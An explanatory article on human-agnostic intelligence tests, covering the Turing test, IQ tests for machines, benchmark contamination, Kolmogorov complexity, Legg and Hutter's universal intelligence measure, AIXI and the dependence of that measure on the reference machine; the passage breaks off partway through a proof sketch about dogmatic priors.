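# Human-agnostic intelligence tests and uneven progress between AI models

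## What a human-agnostic intelligence test is

A human-agnostic intelligence test uses tasks and a scale that do not depend on what humans can do. Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) are instead human-referenced, because their scores only mean something next to human performance. In the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Most later tests report how near a system comes to an average adult, a graduate student or a lawyer. Since the late 1990s, a smaller group of researchers has tried to avoid such comparisons by building human-agnostic tests, mostly from the mathematics of computation and data compression.

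One of their complaints is that scales based on human ability stop at the human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rates systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that a system matches a well-educated adult across ten broad mental abilities. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%. Each ability contributes at most ten points, and GPT-5 already had all ten for mathematics, so a later model that proved theorems beyond any human mathematician would score no higher in that area. An ability that people lack altogether would earn nothing, since the list of abilities comes from a theory of human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this, because they want to define human-level AI.

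The ceiling has already hidden real differences on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that give the player no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system needs for each level with the number a fairly good human tester needed. Credit for a level stops rising once the system is 1.15 times as efficient as the person, and credit for a whole game stops at 100%. If the person took 20 actions, a system that takes 17 and a system that takes 2 get identical credit. In March 2026 the leading systems scored below 1%. On 17 November ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, a score that doesn't show how far the system has surpassed the human testers. For an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human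 baseline at a setting that scored 98.6%.

### Where people enter a test

People can influence a test in three ways. They can write the tasks, and so decide which abilities count. They can supply the answers, and so decide what is treated as correct, including any mistakes they make. They can also set the scale, and so decide what a figure such as "the 90th percentile" means.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Source of the correct answers | Source of the scale |
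|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | The judge, during the conversation | The judge's idea of how a person talks | How often judges mistake the machine for a person |
| IQ test | Psychologists | Psychologists | The results of a human sample |
| Professional exam | Examiners | Examiners | A pass mark and the other candidates |
| Sequence-prediction test (the C-test) | A computer program, within limits that people chose | The shortest program that produces the sequence | The length of that program |

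A machine does well in the Turing test by resembling the people the judges have in mind. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which a judge chatted with one person and one AI system for up to five minutes, then picked the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that role. The results also varied with the judges. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, in the same role, was picked in 45% of its games with undergraduates and 65% with paid online participants, though the instructions differed slightly between the two groups. Judges who picked a witness as the human because it lacked some knowledge tended to be right, so a model had to hide some of what it knew. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, report the common criticism that the Turing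 test is a test of humanness, and recount that a judge once mistook a person for a machine because the person knew too much about Shakespeare.

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that language models are unlikely to pass the test because they aim at exceptional performance and the test rewards average behaviour. But GPT-4.5 has passed, and so has a model tested in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In the Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdicts were right in only 17 of 36 games. GPT-4.5 did best when it played somebody ordinary, which fits Kabbach's premise that the test rewards average behaviour.

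A professional exam has a fixed marking scheme, but a percentile also depends on the other candidates. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez compared the same GPT-4 answers to the bar exam, which American lawyers sit to qualify, with different groups of candidates. GPT-4 was near the 90th percentile of people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July and were trying again. It was below the 69th percentile of people at a July sitting, at about the 62nd of first-time candidates, and at about the 48th of candidates who passed.

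Designers of human-referenced tests disagree about which people to compare AI systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to estimate how the whole world population would do. Even within one test, ARC Prize switched from comparing systems with the second-best human player on each level to using a baseline that one lucky player affects less, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

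The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998, comes closest to not relying on people. Its questions look like the number and letter series in IQ tests, but a computational procedure generates them. The designers kept only series for which one explanation is clearly simpler than the rest. The correct continuation follows from the shortest program for the series, and the length of that program is the question's difficulty. The order of difficulty therefore does not depend on how well anyone did, but people still chose the range. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) explains that the designers used difficulties from 7 to 14 because they found easier series trivial and harder ones a real struggle.

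### Why IQ tests fail for machines

An IQ test, as MIT Technology Review (2015) describes it, consists of a set of questions and a database of earlier results used to convert the number of right answers into a rating. The rating is informative for people because someone who is good at number series is usually good at other kinds of reasoning too, but a computer program need not share that pattern.

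Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, showed this with about 960 lines of Perl code. Their program used keywords to guess each question's type, then applied a fixed method. For a number series, it tried arithmetic progressions, geometric progressions, Fibonacci series and a few other patterns until one fitted. For a question asking for letters that finish one word and begin another, it searched a word list. It had no method for several other common types, including matrices, directions and pictures. On those, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score of a blind guess, which is 1/n for a question with n options.

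Over twelve tests the program averaged 96.27, where the average person would score between 92 and 108. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, with eight above 100, and it did badly on tests that rely on language and general knowledge. Someone had to retype most of the questions in a format the program could read, changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt", for example, which meant first working out what kind of question each one was. The average therefore overstates the program's ability. But the case against the tests hardly depends on the exact figure, because the program could handle only a couple of question types and still scored near the human average.

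In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to test their systems on a new battery of IQ tests that psychologists would devise. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that psychologists could surely find questions that the average person can answer and the Perl program can't. But such a battery would only separate people from current machines, as a CAPTCHA does, and psychologists would have to replace it whenever the machines improved.

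They also object that machines have no population. Psychologists learn how hard a question is by seeing how many people fail it, and what it measures by seeing which other questions the same people get right. A programmer can build a machine that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones, so an "average machine" means nothing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to language models, comparing their test scores to the reading of a heart monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to check for measurement invariance before interpreting a score, meaning that two subjects with the same level of a trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

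The dispute is therefore partly empirical, and the evidence is mixed. Romero and colleagues cite findings that the errors of people and AI systems correlate if researchers find a good measure of difficulty, and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argues for keeping a human reference. However, the human scale that Romero and colleagues use grades a task by the logarithm of the share of humanity that can do it, so a task that nobody can do has no finite grade.

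Human-agnostic design alone did not solve the problem of the Perl program. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program also scored slightly better than people on the C-test and solved some of its more complex items. A precise definition of difficulty does not prevent this if a test contains only one kind of question and someone can write a program for that kind.

### Agents, environments and leaked answers

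A test that covers more than one kind of question needs a common description that fits very different tasks. Legg and Hutter use one from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. It describes a task as an exchange between an agent, the system that acts, and an environment, the process that responds to its actions. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In a number-series test, the observation is the series so far, the action is a guess at the next number, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. In a maze, the observation might be the view from the current square, with a reward at the exit.

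This description assumes nothing about the agent's body, language or schooling, but someone still has to present the task in a form the agent can take in. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe a universal test as one where the task stays the same for every subject and only the interface changes. A fair interface adds no information about the task and hides none.

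A test then needs a collection of tasks and a task distribution, which is a rule that gives each task a weight. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average performance of a system π as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over every task μ in the collection M, p(μ) is the weight of the task, and E[R(π, μ)] is the score that the system can expect on it. The weights can decide which system wins. Suppose that system A expects 0.9 on number series and 0.3 on mazes, while system B expects 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If mazes make up 80% of the weight, B leads by 0.58 to 0.42. Benchmarks, the standard question sets of AI research, often contain such weights by accident. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average counts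 law almost six times as heavily. A human-agnostic test needs a reason for its weights that does not come from human interests, and the usual proposal is to favour simple tasks. Universal intelligence, the measure that Legg and Hutter devised, does this across all computable environments.

Benchmark contamination is a separate threat to any test score. It occurs when test questions and answers leak into a model's training data, so that the model can reproduce an answer without working it out. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) notes that language models have trained on far more practice-test material than a person could memorise. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), outsiders cannot correct for contamination afterwards because the training data is neither public nor fixed.

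Keeping the test secret helps only in part. Official scores on the ARC tests come from hidden tasks made of coloured grids, which reach a model as arrays of digits. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, which matches ARC's own code, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material. It is evidence of familiarity with the format, but does not establish that any hidden answer leaked. A developer may not need the answers, though, because a model can write millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, until little in the hidden test is new to it. A test that generates fresh tasks, as a sequence-prediction test can, stops particular answers from leaking but does not stop this kind of practice,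 and anyone who has the generator can produce as much practice material as they like.

### Kolmogorov complexity and algorithmic probability

If a test is to favour simple tasks, its designers need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what people find simple. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Take two strings of 40 binary digits:

```
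0101010101010101010101010101010101010101
1101000110101110010011101000010110111001
```

The instruction "print 01 twenty times" produces the regular string, and a program for two million digits of the same pattern would be hardly longer. The other string has no obvious pattern, and the shortest program anyone is likely to find for it contains all 40 digits and prints them. Most strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten digits.

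The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, meaning the programming language used. No method can compute this length in general, because proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever with no general way to tell which. The digits of π look random but have a short program, and other random-looking strings may have short programs that nobody has noticed. Designers of working tests therefore use substitutes. The C-test uses a variant by Leonid Levin that adds a penalty for running time to the program's length, which makes the quantity computable.

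Algorithmic probability converts program lengths into weights for prediction. If someone wrote programs by tossing a coin for each binary digit, a particular 10-digit program would turn up about once in 1,024 attempts, and a particular 20-digit one about once in a million. The algorithmic probability of an output is the combined probability of all the programs that produce it, so the short ones contribute the most. After the regular string, "Print 01 for ever" predicts a 0. "Print 01 twenty times, then print only 1s" fits the first 40 digits equally well and predicts a 1, but it is longer because it must include the number twenty and a change of rule. If these additions take 15 digits, the program gets 32,768 times less weight, and the prediction is 0.

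We can expect shorter programs to predict better partly because there are so few of them. About two million programs have 20 binary digits or fewer, whereas there are about a trillion strings of 40 digits. If coin tosses produced a 40-digit string, the chance that any program of 20 digits or fewer would reproduce it is below one in 500,000, so when such a program does fit, coincidence is a poor explanation. A 40-digit program that fits is no evidence of a pattern, since every string has some program about as long as itself. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced algorithmic probability in the 1960s, also proved that if a computable process generates the data, a predictor that gives shorter programs more weight, as algorithmic probability does, has a total expected error that stays below a fixed limit however long the data continue. The limit depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of the process.

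The guarantee holds only if the world contains such processes. If every continuation of every series were equally likely, no predictor would do better than any other on average, which is one form of the "no free lunch" theorems. Hernández-Orallo answers that real problems come from physical laws and living creatures, and that it is unrealistic to treat a problem and its exact opposite as equally probable. Most people would grant this assumption about the world, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

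## Universal intelligence: the Legg–Hutter definition

The best-known measure that rests on this assumption about the world is universal intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would apply to any system, from a fly to a chatbot, and they built it from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, wrote about adapting to circumstances. Others wrote about solving new problems, or achieving whatever one wants in life. All ten describe an individual who interacts with surroundings not fully known in advance and can succeed or fail there. Legg and Hutter condensed this into a definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

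The next step was to turn each part of the phrase into mathematics. The agent and the environment exchange actions, observations and rewards, as in reinforcement learning. The reward stands for the goal, because a tester cannot explain a task in words to a dog or to most programs. Animal trainers use treats for the same reason, but an animal that could do the trick may still fail because it never worked out what the trainer wanted.

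Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" to be every environment that a computer could simulate, given enough time. Nobody could run a test in an environment outside this set, and most environments outside it have no pattern for an agent to learn. Environments in the set can be random, since only the probabilities have to be computable. For example, a very short program can describe a fair coin even though no program can predict its flips.

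### The formula

Hernández-Orallo's general formula for a test leaves two things open, the collection of tasks and the weight of each task. Universal intelligence fills in both:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, as in algorithmic probability.

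As an example of V, suppose that in each round of a game an agent guesses the number of heads in two coin tosses. A right guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5. An agent that always guesses two heads has a V of 0.25.

The shrinking prizes keep the total below 1. Without such a limit, the reward in an endless game could be infinite, and early rewards would have to be weighed against late ones. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and another that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, before it earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at turn 640 and then stays ahead. Reinforcement learning usually handles this problem by discounting, which reduces the value of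 a reward by a fixed percentage for every turn of delay. At 5% per turn, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead. Whatever the percentage, some tasks require planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore let each environment spread its total of at most 1 over time in its own way.

Environments must be weighted unequally, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. The argument for giving simple environments more weight is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. If 10 is the intelligent prediction, a measure of intelligence should give higher scores, on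 average, to agents that make it.

The more intelligent choice does not always turn out best. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes one after another and hands over each one you say yes to, but will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no to that note and live. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, so the weights have to reflect what an agent could reasonably expect.

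K(μ) measures how complicated an environment is, but a complicated environment can be easy. If the environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, the agent doesn't need to understand any of it. The C-test uses program length as the difficulty of a question, but Υ uses it only to weight each environment.

### Why the simplest environments dominate

In an example with three environments, whose complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, a specialist performs perfectly in the simplest and poorly in the other two, while a generalist performs fairly well in all three.

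| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.281 | 0.278 |

The specialist has the higher weighted score, although the generalist does much better in two of the three environments and has a plain average of 0.77 against 0.47. Environment A carries 62% of the total weight and C less than 8%. If the generalist improved from 0.9 to 1.0 in C, it would only tie with the specialist.

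Complicated environments cannot outweigh simple ones in the real sum, even though it has infinitely many terms and there are far more long programs than short ones. Legg and Hutter measure length in a code where no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight to at most 1. Some finite list of environments therefore carries 99% of the total, and all the more complicated environments share the remaining 1%.

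An agent that learns well in C would normally master something as simple as A too, so the generalist in the table is unusual. But the formula doesn't require breadth, which fits poorly with the phrase "wide range of environments". A small improvement in the simplest environments can raise the score more than a huge one in anything as complicated as chess.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

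The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, several years before the measure. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. With unlimited computing time, this agent can evaluate every possible course of action and pick the best. AIXI does the same without knowing its environment, by treating every computable environment as a possibility.

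1. Before the first turn, AIXI gives each computable environment a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each turn it adjusts the weights to the evidence. Environments that made the latest observation and reward likely gain weight, and those that ruled them out drop to zero.
3. For each action open to it, AIXI works out the total reward it would collect from then on, assuming that it also chooses in this way on every later turn. It averages the results over all the remaining environments, using the current weights.
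4. It takes the action with the highest average, receives the next observation and reward, and goes back to step 2.

These steps also determine when AIXI explores. Suppose that ten turns remain and only two programs still fit everything that has happened. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.05 per turn. The right lever gives nothing in the shorter program and 0.1 per turn in the other, which is two bits longer. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. Pulling the left lever every time yields a total of 0.5. Pulling the right lever once and then staying with the better lever yields 1.0 with a probability of 20% and 0.45 with a probability of 80%, an average of 0.56. AIXI therefore tries the right lever, although it expects a reward of only 0.02 from it on that turn. With three turns left, it would stay with the left lever, because there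 would be too little time to benefit from the discovery.

AIXI has the highest Υ by construction. Υ is the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random, where each environment's probability equals its weight. AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises this quantity, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as the optimal policy in a weighted mixture of environments. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence.

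An agent with the highest average can still fail in particular environments. Hutter describes one where the first action sends the agent either to heaven, with a reward of 1 on every later turn, or to hell, with a reward of 0. A second environment swaps the two destinations. No agent can do well in both, because it has to choose before it has any evidence. AIXI can also miss a reward that it could safely have looked for. If the second lever program were seven bits longer than the first instead of two, its probability would be below 1% and AIXI would never pull the right lever. If that lever did give a reward, AIXI would keep earning half of what was available.

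According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. This turned out to be false for some choices of weights, though adding a component that makes the agent explore more can fix the problem.

AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, which complicates comparing it with a trained language model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, advises comparing AIXI with the model's architecture and training algorithm, or comparing the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. The report adds that a more specialised method may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI's advantage is certain only when the set of tasks is broad enough.

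### How simple agents rank

Nobody can calculate Υ for a complicated agent, but Legg and Hutter ranked a few simple ones by argument. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom because it cannot exploit even simple patterns. Only an agent that tries to fail can do worse, and getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that the lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that minimises reward, and that swapping high and low rewards turns this agent into a maximiser.

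Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. It plays chess superbly, but chess has a tiny weight in the score and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. A much cruder agent scores higher because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. It records which actions have led to reward after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

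Two extensions improve on the crude agent. One remembers the last two turns instead of just the last one, so it can succeed in an environment that rewards the agent only for switching between "up" and "down". The other also plans two turns ahead, which helps on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives nothing and sliding down afterward gives a larger reward. Over two turns, climbing and sliding gives about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb.

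This order matches most people's intuitions, and it deals with the Perl program that did well on IQ tests, which would presumably rank near Deep Blue because it learns nothing from rewards. But Deep Blue ranks low because it is narrow and its one good environment is complicated. The specialist in the table is just as narrow, and does well because its one good environment is the simplest. The comparisons are also informal. Legg and Hutter argue that each better agent does better "in general" without calculating any scores, and they concede that theory usually cannot rank more complex agents. They could not say where humans would rank. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

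### The claim that the measure has no human bias

Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence "in no way anthropocentric". They argue that because every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, computation seems to be a fundamental property rather than a product of culture. With a measure that includes all computable environments and weights them by program length, nobody has to choose which abilities matter.

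There is a good case for calling the definition human-agnostic in its tasks and scale, since no person writes the questions or supplies the answers, and no human sample sets the range of scores. But the claim also depends on several premises, and some of these come from human judgement.

One idea behind the definition is that intelligence means success in reaching goals. Legg and Hutter took this from ten definitions of human intelligence that, in their view, shared a perspective. Other definitions in their survey emphasize abstract thinking, knowledge or the capacity to acquire new capacities. Legg and Hutter reply that such abilities count to the extent that they help an agent succeed, and that an intelligence with no goal could not be observed.

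The definition also assumes that a stream of rewards can represent any goal. Critics objected that the universe does not provide rewards, let alone rewards that add up to at most 1. Legg and Hutter agreed that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world, but they treated it as part of the environment for convenience. The assumption about rewards may be unnecessary. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to agents that assign values to whole histories of events, in environments that produce no rewards. The main condition is that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value.

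Legg and Hutter support the preference for simplicity in two ways. They point out that intelligence tests treat 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, which appeals to what people consider intelligent. Solomonoff's theorem on prediction is a better argument for their purpose because it doesn't depend on human judgment, but it assumes that a computable process generates the data. They defend this assumption by noting that all known laws of physics are computable, including those of quantum theory and chaotic systems. If an exception were found, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

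The definition requires choosing a reference machine, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

Even if one accepts all the premises, a measure free of human bias may be a poor guide to performance in the world people live in. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. One could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees for AIXI. A less drastic option, which Legg and Hutter mentioned in their 2007 survey of tests, is to measure complexity relative to some background knowledge, such as the text of Wikipedia. This would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe to somebody who has read Wikipedia. Both changes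 would bring Υ closer to what people care about by reintroducing human choices.

### Nobody can compute the score

No method can calculate K(μ) in general, and the sum has infinitely many terms, so the exact Υ of any interesting agent can't be computed. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If those tests were the definition, somebody could write a program that followed a strict rule and passed them all, and its output would count as random. Something similar happened when Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program to answer IQ questions.

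The comparison is a good defence of the definition, but an ideal is more useful if calculations can at least approach it. Hutter described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choices. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and no finite calculation can tell an exact tie from a very small difference. Another is that the original formula for future reward counts only futures in which the environment never stops. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by changing that formula and accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. A program can approach this weaker version of AIXI, though it cannot calculate how close it has come.

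Approaching the ideal agent takes a great deal of computation. Hutter designed a computable variant that outperforms every other agent with a program of at most l bits and a computing time of at most t. Its own computing time is of the order of t · 2^l, which is about 10³⁰ times t even when l is only 100 bits, a very short program. More efficient approximations exist, but Genewein and colleagues still call the known algorithms impractical. With brute-force algorithms, the computation needed grows very rapidly as intelligence rises steadily.

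A working test of Υ must use a computable substitute for K(μ), such as Levin's variant, and a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype of this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### The missing cost of computation

Υ depends only on what an agent does, so two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second per move and the other a million years.

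An agent can also score highly on Υ without doing anything that looks like thinking. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Leike and Hutter proved a similar result for a version of Υ with discounting, where rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. If an agent uses a table of AIXI's actions for every situation that could arise in the first k turns, then repeats any fixed action for ever, its score can be as close to AIXI's as one likes for large enough k. The table would be finite, but with ten possible responses on each turn, 20 turns would need about 10²⁰ entries, and nobody could fill it in without first computing AIXI's actions.

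Legg and Hutter are content with this. They want an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments, whether by a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They regard a resource limit in the definition as "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, adding one to the definition is superfluous, since every agent anyone can build will obey them anyway. But if someone discovers a far more powerful kind of computation, the limit would be wrong, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that we don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency is a key goal for AI research, and they note that Υ does measure how quickly an agent learns from its experience.

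The rat example is a fair objection to dividing intelligence by brain size. The claim that resource limits are superfluous is weaker. All agents that people can build have finite resources, but some take a second to answer and others a year. In this framework the environment waits for the agent to move, but outside turn-based games the world keeps changing. Υ does not account for how long an agent takes, so a definition meant to capture success in the real world leaves out a common cause of failure there.

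Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, argue that any practical measure has to take computing time into account. They show that simply dividing reward by time fails, because an agent that acts at random and earns 0.1 in a thousandth of a second scores 100 per second, while one that thinks for a second and earns 0.9 scores 0.9. They call fast, random agents like the first "hyperactive".

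Their alternative is a fixed time budget for each environment. The agent spends part of it learning, decides when to stop, and is then scored on its average reward over the rounds it completes in the remaining time. If it never stops learning, it scores zero. Preferably, the environment keeps running while the agent thinks and counts no response as a "pass". The size of the budget can also decide which agent wins, since a slow learner gains from a longer one. Schaul and colleagues suggest running half of the environments with the shortest budget, a quarter with twice as much time, and so on. This gives the most weight to quick tasks, as Υ does to simple ones.

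## How far the definition depends on the choice of reference machine

Universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter knew this when they wrote that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". Nine years later, Leike called the same measure "entirely subjective" in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether there is a non-arbitrary way to choose the language.

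### The invariance theorem

A reference machine is universal if it can run any program written for any other machine, once it has an interpreter, meaning a program that translates. Suppose that the shortest program for some string is 500 bits long on machine V, and that an interpreter for V takes 200 bits on machine U. The interpreter followed by the program is a 700-bit program for U that outputs the string, so the string's complexity on U is at most 700. In general,

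K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s)

where s is any string and K_U(V) is the length of the shortest interpreter for V on U. The same interpreter works for every string. The complexities that two universal machines assign to a string therefore never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. This is the invariance theorem.

For many purposes, the choice of reference machine matters little. If a string needs a billion bits on one machine, an extra 200 bits on another make no practical difference. Changing the machine also adds only a constant to the limit on the total error of Solomonoff's predictor. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and they prove only theorems that hold on every universal machine.

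### Why the constant matters for intelligence

In universal intelligence, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 200 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. Changing the reference machine can therefore change how agents rank, because the invariance theorem only limits how far each environment's complexity can move. Within that limit, one environment may become simpler while another becomes more complex. The ranking would stay the same if every environment's complexity rose by the same 200 bits, since all the scores would shrink by the same factor. The simplest environments have most of the weight, and their programs are shorter than most interpreters, so the limit hardly constrains them.

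A single bit is enough to change the result in the earlier example of a specialist and a generalist. Suppose a different reference machine swaps the complexities of environments A and B.

| Environment | Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
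| C | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | | | 0.181 | 0.303 |

The specialist had scored 0.281 and the generalist 0.278. The generalist's score is now two-thirds higher than the specialist's, although both agents behave as before in every environment.

Müller gives a more drastic example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the algorithmic probability of that string on an ordinary machine is almost certainly about 1 in 2^1,000,000. But you could build a second machine that prints the string when its input is 0 and, when its input begins with 1, runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is also universal, because it can run any program with one extra bit, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half. Most people would say that the second machine is unnatural, but Müller points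 out that the theory has no obvious way to express this.

### Machines on which AIXI fails

Leike and Hutter used similar constructions to challenge AIXI's status as the top scorer. In one proof, they work out the first action that AIXI takes and arrange Hutter's example of heaven and hell so that this action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. On the resulting measure, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

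A defender can correctly reply that the wrong AIXI was tested, because one that used the new machine for its own starting weights would choose a different first action and get the highest score. This shows that each reference machine has its own AIXI. Genewein and colleagues still describe AIXI as the upper bound of the measure, which is true as long as the agent and the measure use the same machine.

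Leike and Hutter also proved a result that keeps the measure fixed and changes only AIXI's machine. It starts from the lookup table described earlier, which comes close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves. With a discount of 5% per turn, 100 moves are enough, because later rewards make up only 0.6% of the possible total. Storing the first moves of the worst possible agent instead gives a computable agent, in effect a fixed script, whose score is very close to the minimum.

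To make AIXI follow the script, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent does so, but never gives any reward again after the first departure. They call a set of weights that favors this environment a dogmatic prior. Suppose that this environment gets half of the total weight and the usual mixture gets 0.5%.

1. On these weights, AIXI gives the punishing environment a probability of 99%.
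2. If AIXI departs from the script, it has at most a 1% chance of ever receiving another reward, so departing is worth less than 0.01.
3. If AIXI keeps to the script, it expects whatever the script would earn in the usual mixture. It therefore follows the script whenever that amount is above 0.01.
4. Both possibilities predict exactly the same observations until a departure, so nothing AIXI sees on the way can change the 99%.

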